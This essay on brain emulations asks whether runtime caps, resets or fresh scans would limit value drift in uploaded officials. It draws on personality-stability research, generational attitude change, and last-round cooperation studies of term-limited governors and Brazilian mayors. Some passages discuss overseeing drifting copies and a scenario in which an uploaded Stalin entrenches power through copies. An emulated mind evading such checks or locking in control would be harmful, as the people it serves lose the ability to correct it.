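A correlation of 0.31 is low. If people vary equally at both ages, the typical gap between someone's relative positions on the two occasions is

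typical gap = √(2 × (1 − correlation)) standard deviations

Differences between people on a trait are usually measured in standard deviations. Two strangers, whose scores have a correlation of 0, typically differ by 1.41 standard deviations. A woman of 66 typically differs from herself at 16 by 1.17, so on any one trait she is only a little closer to her 16-year-old self than to a random classmate at that age.

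### A Scottish study that found almost nothing

Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, looked for stability over an even longer period and at first seemed to find none. In 1950, teachers had rated 1,208 Scottish children on six characteristics, such as perseverance and stability of moods. The researchers traced as many as they could, and 174 agreed to take part at age 77. These participants rated themselves on the same characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The later ratings showed no significant positive correlation with the teachers' ratings on any characteristic.

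Damian and colleagues blame the methods. The Scottish study used one question for each characteristic, and the people who answered it in 1950 were not the people who answered it in 2013. A rough calculation supports them. When the 77-year-olds and their friends or relatives rated the same characteristic at the same time, their answers correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48. If the teachers would have agreed with them no better than that, and the true stability was 0.31, the researchers should have expected to see

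0.31 × 0.26 = 0.08 to 0.31 × 0.48 = 0.15

With 174 people, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so a true correlation of that size could easily look like zero. Harris and colleagues also used a more complex model that allowed for differences between raters, and estimated a stability of 0.26 for moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness. The second figure narrowly missed significance, however, and the model depends on strong assumptions. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the American one is the better guide.

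Both studies began in adolescence, when personality changes quickly, so they probably exaggerate how much an emulation of a 40-year-old would change in fifty years. Harris and colleagues describe an earlier study of middle-aged men whose scores thirty years apart had correlations of 0.28 to 0.74, depending on the trait. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and estimated that the correlation over a standard interval of 6.7 years rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70.

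### Which way people change

On average, people seem to become somewhat more reliable as they age. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (Roberts et al., 2006) combined 92 samples and found that people became more conscientious, emotionally stable and socially confident, especially between the ages of 20 and 40. Damian and colleagues found changes in the same direction. Over fifty years, the average trait changed by 0.63 standard deviations, and a measure of maturity close to conscientiousness changed by more than 1.3.

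Later work with much larger samples makes the trend look smaller. Bleidorn and colleagues, in *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), used average scores from more than 240,000 people and found slightly less change over the whole of life than earlier researchers had estimated, though emotional stability rose more than they had thought. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, analysed eight panels, which are surveys that return to the same people, from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. They had data on 166,971 people and estimated the average change between the ages of 15 and 90:

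| Measure | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |
| Importance of religion | +0.35 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 |
| Openness | −0.54 |
| Extraversion | −0.78 |

Wright and colleagues tried to separate the effects of age from those of birth year and historical period. Damian and colleagues followed a single generation from 1960 to about 2010, so some of the change they found may have come from changes in the country rather than age.

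The trend is also not universal. In *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021) followed 1,110 adults of Mexican origin for up to 12 years and found small declines in all five traits, including conscientiousness. Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) argues that a representative German panel showed little personality change of any kind between 2005 and 2017.

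Projecting these averages very far would be a mistake. A change of one standard deviation every fifty years would put an emulation eight standard deviations from its starting point after 400 years, far beyond almost any human who has ever lived. The trend must slow eventually, and for most people much of the change happens by 40. Some of the change probably comes from holding a job, living with a partner and bringing up children, and an emulation might do none of these after its scan.

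### Values and politics

Many studies of values use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that sorts ten values into four groups. Self-transcendence (care for other people and for nature) conflicts with self-enhancement (power and achievement), and conservation (security, conformity and tradition) conflicts with openness to change (independence, novelty and pleasure).

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years. People's priorities were highly stable, with the partial exception of conservation values among women. Older people put more weight on conservation and self-transcendence than younger people did, which suggests that people come to care more about tradition and others as they age. But when the researchers followed the same individuals, the average importance of both groups of values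 fell slightly. Over only three years, a change in the national mood could hide the effect of ageing.

Two German studies lasting 18 and 26 years found that people gradually came to value self-enhancement less, and self-transcendence and conservation more. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* used 11 years of data from 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, and found that participants' values kept changing until late adulthood, fastest in the younger groups. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that self-interest and materialism declined over three years, and that values were nearly as stable as personality traits.

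Noisy questionnaires make it hard to measure exactly how stable values are. In Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues' *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, 270 people in their twenties answered the same questions three times at four-year intervals. The correlations averaged 0.69 for the first interval and 0.77 for the second. Much of the apparent change over four years may be error, because in another study people answered twice within six weeks and the correlation was only 0.75, though few people revise their values in that time.

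When values change, they seem to change together. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four studies in which people who came to care more about one value also came to care slightly more about compatible values and less about conflicting ones. If an emulated official started to care more about power, her concern for other people's welfare would probably weaken. Her assessors might notice either change, even if she hid the other.

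Political views are also fairly stable. In *Do People Really Become More Conservative as They Age?* (2020), Peterson, Smith and Hibbing used a survey that followed Americans from their last year of high school in 1965 until 1997, when they were about 50. Most kept similar views. Among those whose views changed, liberals became conservative more often than conservatives became liberal. Public opinion can shift much faster than individuals' views do, partly because younger generations replace older ones.

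### When minds are easiest to change

Researchers disagree about when in life people's attitudes are most open to change. Some think people form their views in their late teens and early twenties and then mostly keep them, which is called the "impressionable years" account. Others think attitudes keep getting firmer throughout life. A third group thinks attitudes are firmest in middle age and become easier to change again in old age.

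Krosnick and Alwin (1989), who compared Americans of different ages in election surveys, found that attitudes were least stable among people aged 18 to 25 and that stability increased little after that, which fits the first account. Visser and Krosnick (1998) found that people were more open to persuasion in early and late adulthood than in between, which fits the third. Findings on personality also conflict. Roberts and DelVecchio found that stability rose until at least 50, while Bleidorn and colleagues found little increase after 25. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, note that studies have not consistently found a decline in stability in old age.

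For emulations, the cause of the pattern matters more than its exact shape. If young people are impressionable because their brains are still developing, a person scanned at 40 has permanently passed that stage. If they are impressionable because they are leaving home, starting work and meeting new kinds of people, uploading could make a 40-year-old impressionable again. Any rise in impressionability in old age would not affect emulations if it comes from bodily decline, but it might affect them when they retire if it comes from losing a career and a social position.

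### How much people expect to change

Before a long appointment, an operator might ask the candidate whether she expects to care about the same things in a century. Some evidence suggests she would underestimate how much she will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change in their personality, tastes and Schwartz's ten values than people ten years older reported.

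People could produce this result by exaggerating how much they had changed in the past. To check, the researchers used data from Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were closer to what people remembered than to what people predicted. This check covered only personality, so it doesn't show whether people misjudge their values in the same way.

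The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection. Suppose everyone's extraversion will move by one point in the next decade, and is equally likely to go up or down. Each person's best guess of her future score is her present score. The researchers would then record a predicted change of zero and an actual change of one, although nobody had made a mistake. An operator could avoid this problem by asking how far the candidate thinks her values might move, rather than where they will end up.

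Wright and colleagues tested a related belief by asking 887 American adults how much various things change on average between ages 15 and 90. People rated the Big Five personality traits among the most stable, but in the panel data these traits had changed about as much as life satisfaction and self-esteem, and sometimes more. This suggests that a committee would underestimate how much an appointee might change, though it doesn't show that people misjudge themselves, because the question was about people in general.

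### Do changes add up?

A simple calculation shows why so much depends on whether changes last. Many copies of one emulation start from the same saved state and live separate lives. Every subjective year, each copy's concern for the people it serves moves up or down at random, typically by 0.1 standard deviations. The spread is the standard deviation of the copies' net changes from their starting point.

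If every change is permanent, each copy follows a random walk:

spread = 0.1 × √(subjective years)

In the second model, something pulls each copy back towards its starting point by five per cent of the distance each year:

next year's distance = 0.95 × this year's distance + new random change

The spread then grows only until the pull balances the random changes, which happens at 0.1 ÷ √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.32.

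| Model | After 25 years | After 100 years | After 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Pull back of 5 per cent a year | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Suppose a copy becomes dangerous once its concern for others has fallen by one standard deviation. In the random walk, about 2 per cent of copies are past that threshold after 25 years, 16 per cent after a century and 31 per cent after 400 years. A 100-year cap would therefore prevent about half of the dangerous cases expected at 400 years, and a shorter cap would prevent more.

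With the pull back, about one copy in a thousand is past the line at any time, whether it has lived for one century or ten, so a cap of a century would achieve almost nothing. To reduce the spread noticeably, the cap would have to be a few years at most, since the spread is already 0.2 after five years. Copies would still cross the line and come back at different times, so a mind that lived for ten thousand years would probably be dangerous for some part of its life. Occasional assessments would help with that more than an age limit would.

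*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), by the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey, is the best attempt to tell these two kinds of change apart in people. It uses an American survey in which people answer the same questions three times, two years apart. A woman might answer 3 on a seven-point scale the first time and 5 the second. If she has changed her mind for good, her third answer should be close to 5. If she has a settled view of about 4 and her answers vary around it, her third answer should be close to 4, and her first answer should predict it as well as her second does.

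Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. On most of them, people's answers looked more like variation around a settled view than lasting change. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people and on prominent public issues.

This is good news for long-lived emulations, but the evidence covers only four years. A random walk with yearly changes of 0.1 would have moved people by just 0.2 standard deviations in that time, which is easy to miss when each measurement is one survey answer. People might also have settled views that slowly wander. If the settled point in the second model moved by 0.05 a year, the total spread after 25 years would be about 0.4, close to the 0.31 for a fixed point, but it would pass 1.0 by 400 years. No human study is long enough to rule that out. Operators could check by running copies and comparing their spread after 25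 and 100 subjective years. In a random walk, the spread should double between those two points.

The yearly change of 0.1 is also only an assumption, and it may be too low for personality. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) estimates from old studies that people's scores correlate at 0.96 from one year to the next. If the population stays equally varied, that implies a typical random change of √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 a year. A random walk with steps that large would reach a spread of 1.0 after about 13 years. With a pull back of five per cent, the spread would level off at about 0.9. That is less reassuring than 0.32, but a late cap would still not reduce it.

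### What the pull is towards

In the second model, each mind returns to its own starting point, but a mind might instead drift towards the average person. Suppose that operators chose a woman because she was two standard deviations more honest than average. If that gap shrinks by five per cent a year, her copies' expected honesty would be 1.2 standard deviations above average after ten years, 0.55 after 25 and 0.15 after 50. The copies would stay close to one another, so nobody would notice the drift by comparing them.

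Fraley and Roberts (2005) explain in *Patterns of Continuity* that the correlation between people's first score and their later ones should keep falling towards zero if they gradually lose whatever made them different, but level off above zero if they have a lasting core. Fraley and Roberts combined studies of neuroticism in childhood and early adulthood, and the correlations levelled off at about 0.2 to 0.3.

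The fifty-year study also suggests that part of personality lasts. If a yearly correlation of 0.96 compounded, it would fall to 0.13 after fifty years, but Damian and colleagues found 0.31. That is still low. A teenager two standard deviations above her classmates' average on some trait could expect to be only about 0.6 above it at 66. Adults probably keep more of what makes them unusual, but a lineage chosen for exceptional honesty would have further to fall toward the average than one chosen for being typical.

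Damian and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion about average scores. These moved further in fifty years than they usually do in ten, which suggests that people keep maturing rather than returning to a fixed point. Both findings can be true, because a whole generation can become steadily more responsible while its most responsible members remain, to some extent, the same people. An emulation could likewise keep part of its individual character while changing a great deal in the same direction as all its copies.

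### The first years after uploading

Neither model allows for the possibility that most of the change comes at the start. A newly emulated person has lost her body, may have hundreds of copies, and knows that someone could pause or delete her. She might never see her family again except in slow motion. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies in which people's values shifted after migration, having children, a terrorist attack or a financial crisis. Uploading could be a bigger upheaval than any of these. Errors in the emulation's learning rules might also take effect early.

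Suppose uploading eventually moves a person's values by one standard deviation, and half of the remaining change happens each subjective year. After five subjective years, 97 per cent of the change is complete. If she runs at 1,000 times human speed, those five years take less than two calendar days. A cap of 100 subjective years would then let her work for 95 more subjective years with her new values.

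Monthly resets would do better, because each copy would stop after about six per cent of the change. But every copy would spend its whole life in the most disorienting month of being an emulation, and the problem would return in any job that needed a longer term. The operators could instead let one copy settle for ten subjective years before giving it any power, which would take less than four days of real time at the same speed. They could test it and let the original saved state question it before anyone depended on it, then use it as the new starting point if they were satisfied.

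### Copies, speed and isolation

A correlation of 0.31 describes how a large group of different people changed. Because each of them lived only once, it can't show how differently one person might have turned out. If most change comes from a built-in pattern of development, a thousand copies of one woman could all change in the same way. If it comes from chance events, the copies could end up very different, and the most extreme ones would matter most. In the random walk, the furthest of a thousand copies after a century would be about 3.2 standard deviations from the start in the harmful direction. With the pull back, it would be about 1.0, so one copy would be at the edge of danger even in the reassuring model.

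The faster an emulation runs, the fewer outside events it experiences per subjective year. A financial crisis that comes once in ten objective years comes once in 10,000 subjective years for an emulation at a speed factor of 1,000. The emulation's values might therefore change more slowly per subjective year than a person's do, unless it lived among other fast emulations who had crises of their own. Some of the change in older people's values may also come from retiring or from knowing that they have little time left, and these causes might not apply to an emulation with no fixed end to its life.

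Isolation could matter most, because it might remove the influences that return people to their usual character. Twin studies suggest that personality becomes more stable between childhood and adulthood mainly because of people's environments. Friends expect people to behave as they always have, and people choose jobs and partners that suit their existing character. A researcher who works alone in a simulation for two hundred years would have none of these influences. She would also have fewer new experiences to change her, so she might stay much the same, but she might also change slowly with nothing to reverse it. The closest human examples are prisoners and hermits, none of whom has been alone for nearly that long.

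## Whether replacement freezes values or renews them

When a runtime cap removes an official, someone has to replace them. An official's values might shift by a fraction of a standard deviation during a term, while two strangers typically differ by about 1.4 standard deviations on any one trait. The choice of successor can therefore change the values held in an office more than the previous official's whole term did, or it can prevent any change.

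### One library, ten terms

Imagine that brain emulation had been possible in 1972, and that an American city had asked an emulation of a woman scanned at 40 to decide which books its public libraries could lend. She runs at human speed, and each term lasts five years. By 2022 the city has filled the post ten times.

The city could restart the original saved state each time, as in Shulman's reset proposal. It could start each term from a later saved state, taken on the outgoing official's last day. Or it could scan a new 40-year-old. By the tenth appointment, in 2017, these rules produce very different officials:

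| Successor | Birth year | What she remembers in 2017 | Years in the post so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original saved state | 1932 | 1932 to 1972 | 0 |
| Later saved state | 1932 | 1932 to 2017 | 45 |
| Fresh scan of a 40-year-old | 1977 | 1977 to 2017 | 0 |

The official in the first row needs a briefing on 45 years of history before she can start. The official in the second row is the same mind the city would have had with no limit, so the limit makes no practical difference.

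Using a later saved state changes the office more if the city runs ten copies at once and promotes the one whose decisions it likes best. If each copy's values wander at random by 0.1 standard deviations a year and every change lasts, the promoted copy's values will typically have moved 0.34 standard deviations in the city's preferred direction by the end of a term. After ten terms, the total is 3.4, whereas a single unselected copy would typically have moved only 0.7, in either direction. Even if each copy's values returned towards their 1972 position by five per cent of the distance each year, selection would still move the office's values by about 1.3 over the ten terms.

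### Who would have stopped banning books

In 1972, 42 per cent of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that support was 55 per cent among people aged 45 or over, 37 per cent among those aged 27 to 44, and 25 per cent among those younger. By 2019 only a quarter of Americans supported a ban, mainly because older people had died, as views within each of these generations had hardly changed.

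A 40-year-old picked at random in 1972 therefore had about a 37 per cent chance of favouring the ban. Restarting her would have left that chance unchanged, and letting her carry on would probably have changed it little. Fresh scans would have lowered it to about 25 per cent.

Many other attitudes follow the same pattern. Vaisey and Lizardo (2016), quoted in New Savanna's *Is cultural change driven by your peers or, in effect, your death* (2018), analysed 164 questions from American surveys between 1972 and 2014. Birth year generally predicted people's answers better than survey year did, especially on values and morality. It was less predictive of attitudes to legal and political institutions. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) found that differences between generations exceeded changes within them on 195 of 283 survey measures. *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey,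 2023) attributes about 85 per cent of the change in attitudes to interracial marriage to generational replacement.

The best-known exception is how Americans view gay and lesbian couples. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) describes earlier studies in which people who changed their minds contributed much more to the shift in attitudes than newcomers did. An official who stayed in office from 1972 might well have changed along with everyone else, while one who restarted every five years would have had to catch up from 1972 each time.

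People seem least likely to change their minds about subjects they find hard to discuss. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) compared 56 survey questions in eight countries and found that opinions on the more sensitive ones changed more through generational replacement. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suggest that these beliefs may be central to people's view of the world, and that people hear less about what others think on these subjects. If emulations behave the same way, a long-serving emulated official would be slowest to reconsider some of the moral questions that matter most.

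How far these findings apply to emulations is uncertain. Researchers can't completely separate the effects of age, birth year and current events, because age and birth year together determine the year of the survey. The people surveyed also had ageing brains, so an emulation might stay more open to new ideas than they did. And the studies measure only whether opinions changed, not whether the new ones were better.

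### Rulers who do not die

*AGI and Lock-in* lists ageing and death among the things that have unsettled governments in the past. A dictator's successor may have different views, and a democracy's voters are gradually replaced by their children. The paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Sandberg, in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, since most dictators probably lose power some other way before old age removes them. Ageing would then matter mainly for the few secure enough to die in office.

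Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a scenario in which Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and puts copies of himself in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Capping each copy's life at ten years would not weaken this regime if a new copy from the same file replaced each old one. The cap might even strengthen the regime, because no copy would have long to mellow.

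Hanson doubts that immortality is enough to keep values stable. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he notes that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. But firms and nations keep replacing their members, which may be one reason they change, so they are weak evidence about an institution that one saved mind staffs for ever. Hanson also notes that individual people's values change during their lives, which is a better reason to doubt that a later saved state would stay loyal.

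*AGI and Lock-in* gives four reasons why human goals drift: ageing, social pressure, new information or arguments, and physical conditions such as hunger. An emulation need not go hungry, and its makers might be able to prevent some of the effects of ageing. Restarting it also erases any changes caused by social pressure and new arguments. But the official who wakes in 2017 with no memory of anything after 1972 has to learn about the intervening years before she can judge a book published during them, and what she learns might change her.

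The operators could compare copies that had received different briefings, although that would miss any change the copies all shared. An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to investigate troubling ideas. If it had enough power, it could also stop everyone else from investigating them, or halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. Keeping the office's values fixed would then harm people outside it.

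### When an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still doing research. These scientists had worked in 3,076 narrow subfields, which the researchers compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

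After a star's death, former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for the most influential papers, with the number that ended up in the top one per cent by citations rising by about 38 per cent. Most of the growth came from scientists who had worked on other subjects, few of whom were beginners. They wrote about the subfield's usual topics but drew on newer research and on work from outside it. They did not generally overturn the subfield's accepted ideas.

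The stars had not kept these people out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the main government funding panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. Newcomers also seemed less common where a star's surviving co-authors had influence over funding or journals, although this evidence is weaker.

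Nobody replaced these scientists with copies, but a laboratory could end an emulated star's career and restart her from a state saved five years earlier. Outsiders would then face almost the same formidable rival, and the field would lose five years of her learning, perhaps without gaining any newcomers. To get the benefit that the study found, the laboratory would probably have to leave her place open or give it to someone else.

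The study also gives little reason to delete her. According to Azoulay and colleagues, earlier research found little sign that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than beginners do. If the problem is that a star intimidates people, slow retirement might solve it as well as deletion would, provided her old team did not guard the field for her. The researchers left the stars' own papers out of their counts, so the results don't show that a field was better off overall without its star. They also warn against applying the results to sciences that organise research differently.

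### Young humans as the source of new minds

Hanson expects fresh scans of young humans to replace worn-out emulations. These scans would bring in young brains, but at high speeds they would bring in very little new culture. At a speed factor of 1,000, a working life of 300 subjective years takes 110 days, and ten in a row take three objective years, so all ten recruits would belong to the same human generation. If the library official ran at that speed, her ten terms would be over in 18 days. Successive officials would be born 25 years apart only if each served for 25,000 subjective years.

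The recruits would also know nothing about the emulations' recent history. To emulations that had lived through 300 years since the last scan, a young human would seem a little like a visitor from the early eighteenth century. She would share the values of today's biological people, so a steady supply of recruits might keep emulations closer to the humans they work for, but it would do much less to correct mistakes that those humans still make.

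If few young people volunteered, operators could still fill every post, because they can copy one scan as often as they like, but they would have fewer people to choose from. If only a few hundred people volunteered each year, copies of a handful of them might hold most of the important posts. If nobody volunteered, operators would have to use old scans. They could still choose among many different people, but every recruit's knowledge and values would date from before the last scan.

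The quality of the society that raises the recruits also limits how much renewal fresh scans can bring. In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reasons that a system can last for eons only if some level of it does not decay. For emulations, that level might be human society, but he worries that parts of it, including law and regulation, are decaying too.

Emulations could also change human culture before recruiting from it. If young people grew up with emulated teachers and officials, a newly scanned person might already share many of the officials' beliefs. Forethought describes a stronger version of this problem, in which people who could choose the next generation's preferences might entrench their own moral views and lose whatever progress depends on newcomers who see things differently.

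### Rare lasting mistakes or frequent short ones

Even careful testers will sometimes approve the wrong person. Suppose each fresh appointee has a one per cent chance of being bad, and nobody finds out afterwards. Suppose also that a later saved state has the same chance of going bad at the start of each term, and that a bad one stays bad.

| Successor | Chance of at least one bad term in ten | Average number of bad terms |
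|---|---|---|
| Original saved state | 1 per cent | 0.10 |
| Later saved state | 9.6 per cent | 0.53 |
| Fresh scan | 9.6 per cent | 0.10 |

The original saved state and the fresh scans produce the same average number of bad terms, but the original is either good for all ten terms or bad for all ten. That is a reason to prefer the original for an army, which could seize power in a single term. Fresh scans may suit a library better, because it can recover from one bad official when the next puts the books back. Later saved states do worst on this measure, but they keep the experience that the other two rules discard.

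The calculation leaves out mistakes that the testers share. In 1972, testers over 45 would probably have seen nothing wrong with a candidate who wanted to ban communist books, since most people their age agreed with her. Restarting her would have preserved that opinion for fifty years. Fresh scans could have corrected it, but the city would have had to accept officials it knew nothing about, including a tenth who was born five years after it adopted the rule.

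*AGI and Lock-in* suggests it might be good to keep some things fixed, such as basic human rights, and to let institutions change only through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The city could restart the same official by default and let voters replace her with a fresh scan at the end of any term. Hanson is wary of giving a central body the power to hold back changes in values, because the body might use it to make its own values permanent.

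The library could also mix generations. Vaisey raises the idea that older generations may steady a culture, much as statisticians stop a model from following every quirk in its latest data. Suppose the library had a board of ten and replaced its longest-serving member with a fresh scan every five years. Newcomers would become a majority with the sixth appointment, 25 years after the first. A moral fashion that lasted 20 years would therefore never gain a majority through new appointments alone. Support for a real moral discovery would also take 25 years to reach a majority, unless some of the older members came to accept it.

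## What a known end does to behaviour, and which minds accept it

Each member of that library board would know from her first day when she had to leave. In her last months she might stop training newcomers, or push through a decision she had been too cautious to make earlier, because nobody could punish her for it. A limit can also change which minds people copy, since some minds will accept an end to their lives and others will refuse. An approaching end could affect a single copy within a week, but the mix of minds would change only over many rounds of copying.

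### A game with a last round

Economists study last rounds with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two officials each choose whether to help or cheat the other. If both help, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the helper gets nothing. In a single round, an official gets more points by cheating, whatever the other does.

Repeating the game gives them a reason to help. Suppose each official helps until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. If the chance of another round is always p, the expected totals are

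always helping = 3 ÷ (1 − p)

cheating from now on = 5 + p ÷ (1 − p)

Helping is at least as good as cheating when p is one half or more. For example, helping brings 30 points and cheating 14 when p is 0.9, but helping brings only 4.3 and cheating 5.4 when p is 0.3.

A known last round removes this reason, at least in theory. If the officials know they will play exactly 100 rounds, neither can retaliate after the hundredth, so both cheat in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they cheat in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, which economists call backward induction, assumes that both officials care only about their own points and that each is sure the other will reason the same way.

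Operators could avoid a known last round by ending copies at random. If each copy has a one per cent chance of ending after each week, the average copy runs for 100 weeks, and p, the chance of continuing, stays at 0.99 throughout. But about four per cent of copies would end within their first month, and five per cent would run for more than 300 weeks. An operator who wanted a cap because nobody had tested copies beyond 100 weeks would not accept this method.

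Two copies of the same emulation are also likely to reason alike. If a copy thinks there is a probability q that the other will make the same choice, it expects 3q points when it helps and 5 − 4q when it cheats. Helping looks better whenever q is above 5/7, even in the last round. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to help, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

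### What players do as the end approaches

People cooperate much more than backward induction predicts, but they usually stop near the end. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), students at New York University played up to 30 games, each with a new partner. Every game lasted four rounds in some sessions and eight in others, and the students knew the length in advance. Some sessions also had a stronger temptation to cheat.

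| Version of the game | Helped in the first round, games 1–15 | Games 16–30 | Helped in the last round, games 1–15 | Games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds, mild temptation | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Eight rounds, strong temptation | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Four rounds, mild temptation | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Four rounds, strong temptation | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |

With practice, most players learned to help until a chosen round and to cheat after that. In the most cooperative version, cooperation usually broke down about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated 1,000 games. More than 80 per cent of the simulated players still helped in the first round of that version, while cooperation in the other three soon fell below 10 per cent. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's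 dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) found something similar in simulated evolution, where cooperation could flourish for long periods before it died out.

Longer games might encourage cooperation because people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues found a better explanation. Imagine a player who will either cheat throughout or help until her partner cheats. In a longer game, a good partnership brings her more, but trusting the wrong partner still costs her only one bad round. With the officials' payoffs, helping is better if the chance that her partner is a helper of this kind is more than

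1 ÷ (2 × number of rounds − 3)

That is 20 per cent for four rounds and about half of one per cent for 100. In the experiment, the eight-round game with strong temptation and the four-round game with mild temptation had the same threshold, 41 per cent. About half the players helped in the first round of each, although one game was twice as long.

By this reasoning, an emulation with a long term has good reason to cooperate for most of it, and the danger is mostly near the end. A short term gives it less reason to start cooperating. But frequent resets help, because the students learned to cheat earlier only after playing many games. A copy started from a state saved before its first term lacks that experience, though its predecessors' notes could pass on what they learned. The students were also playing for a total of $12 to $35 each, and none faced deletion when the game ended.

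### Governors who cannot run again

Some American states limit how long a governor can serve. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, Besley and Case (1995) compared governors who could stand again with those who could not, using data from 1950 to 1986. States taxed and spent more when the governor could not stand again, though only under Democrats. When they extended the data to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect had gradually faded over time.

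*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) offers an explanation. In the 1950s, most governors with a term limit could serve only one term. Over the next few decades, many states began to allow two, so more of the governors in their final term had already won re-election. These governors had less reason to please voters than newcomers who could stand again, but they had more experience, and voters had already removed many of the worst governors.

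To separate these effects, they studied 14 states that moved from one term to two. First-term governors who could stand again spent about five per cent less per person, taxed about four per cent less and had economic growth about 0.7 percentage points higher than those who could not. Among governors who could not stand again, those in their second term spent about four per cent less and taxed three per cent less than those in their first. Losing a reason to please voters therefore had about as large an effect as the gain from experience and selection, which would explain why the overall effect faded.

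Lower spending is a questionable measure of good government, since some voters want more public services. Most of the 14 states were in the South, which changed in many other ways during the period, although the researchers found similar results in the states outside it. They could not separate the effects of experience from those of selection, because a governor gets a second term only by winning an election. Operators of emulations could separate them easily by giving several copies of the same mind different amounts of experience. If experience mattered most, resets would discard the experience that made up for the effects of a final term.

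The length of a term may also affect behaviour. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length*, found that states that moved from two-year to four-year terms for governors cut both spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of GDP. This finding may not carry over to emulations, because shorter terms also meant more frequent elections, and an emulation on a fixed term might face none.

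A final term can also be useful because an official has less reason to pretend. Smart and Sturm's *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* argues that a term limit makes office less valuable, so politicians act more on their own preferences and voters can more easily see whom to reject. Testers could apply this idea before an appointment by telling one copy of a mind that it had a week left and another that it had a century, then comparing how each treated people who could no longer do anything for it. If only the copy that expected a century was considerate, that mind would be a poor choice for a job with a fixed end.

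### Brazilian mayors and the money that went missing

Better evidence on dishonesty comes from Brazil, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how towns chosen by lottery had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used audits of 476 towns. Auditors linked 5.5 per cent of the money they checked to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors. After allowing for other differences between the towns, Ferraz and Finan estimated that mayors who could be re-elected misused 27 per cent less money than those who could not.

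Ferraz and Finan tested whether second-term mayors were more corrupt because they had had longer to learn how to steal, or were more skilled politicians. The difference remained when they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had equal political experience, and with those who went on to win re-election. They also compared towns where the previous mayor had barely won with towns where he or she had barely lost, and again found less corruption under first-term mayors. The gap reached nine percentage points in towns without local media, but there was little difference where local media or public prosecutors were present.

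A later study makes the effect look less reliable. In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) used GPT-4 to extract the findings from 2,197 audit reports covering 2003 to 2015. Auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under a first-term mayor, but the differences in the number of cases and the share of money were small and could have been due to chance. GPT-4's figures for the share of money agreed only moderately with those of human readers, who often disagreed with one another.

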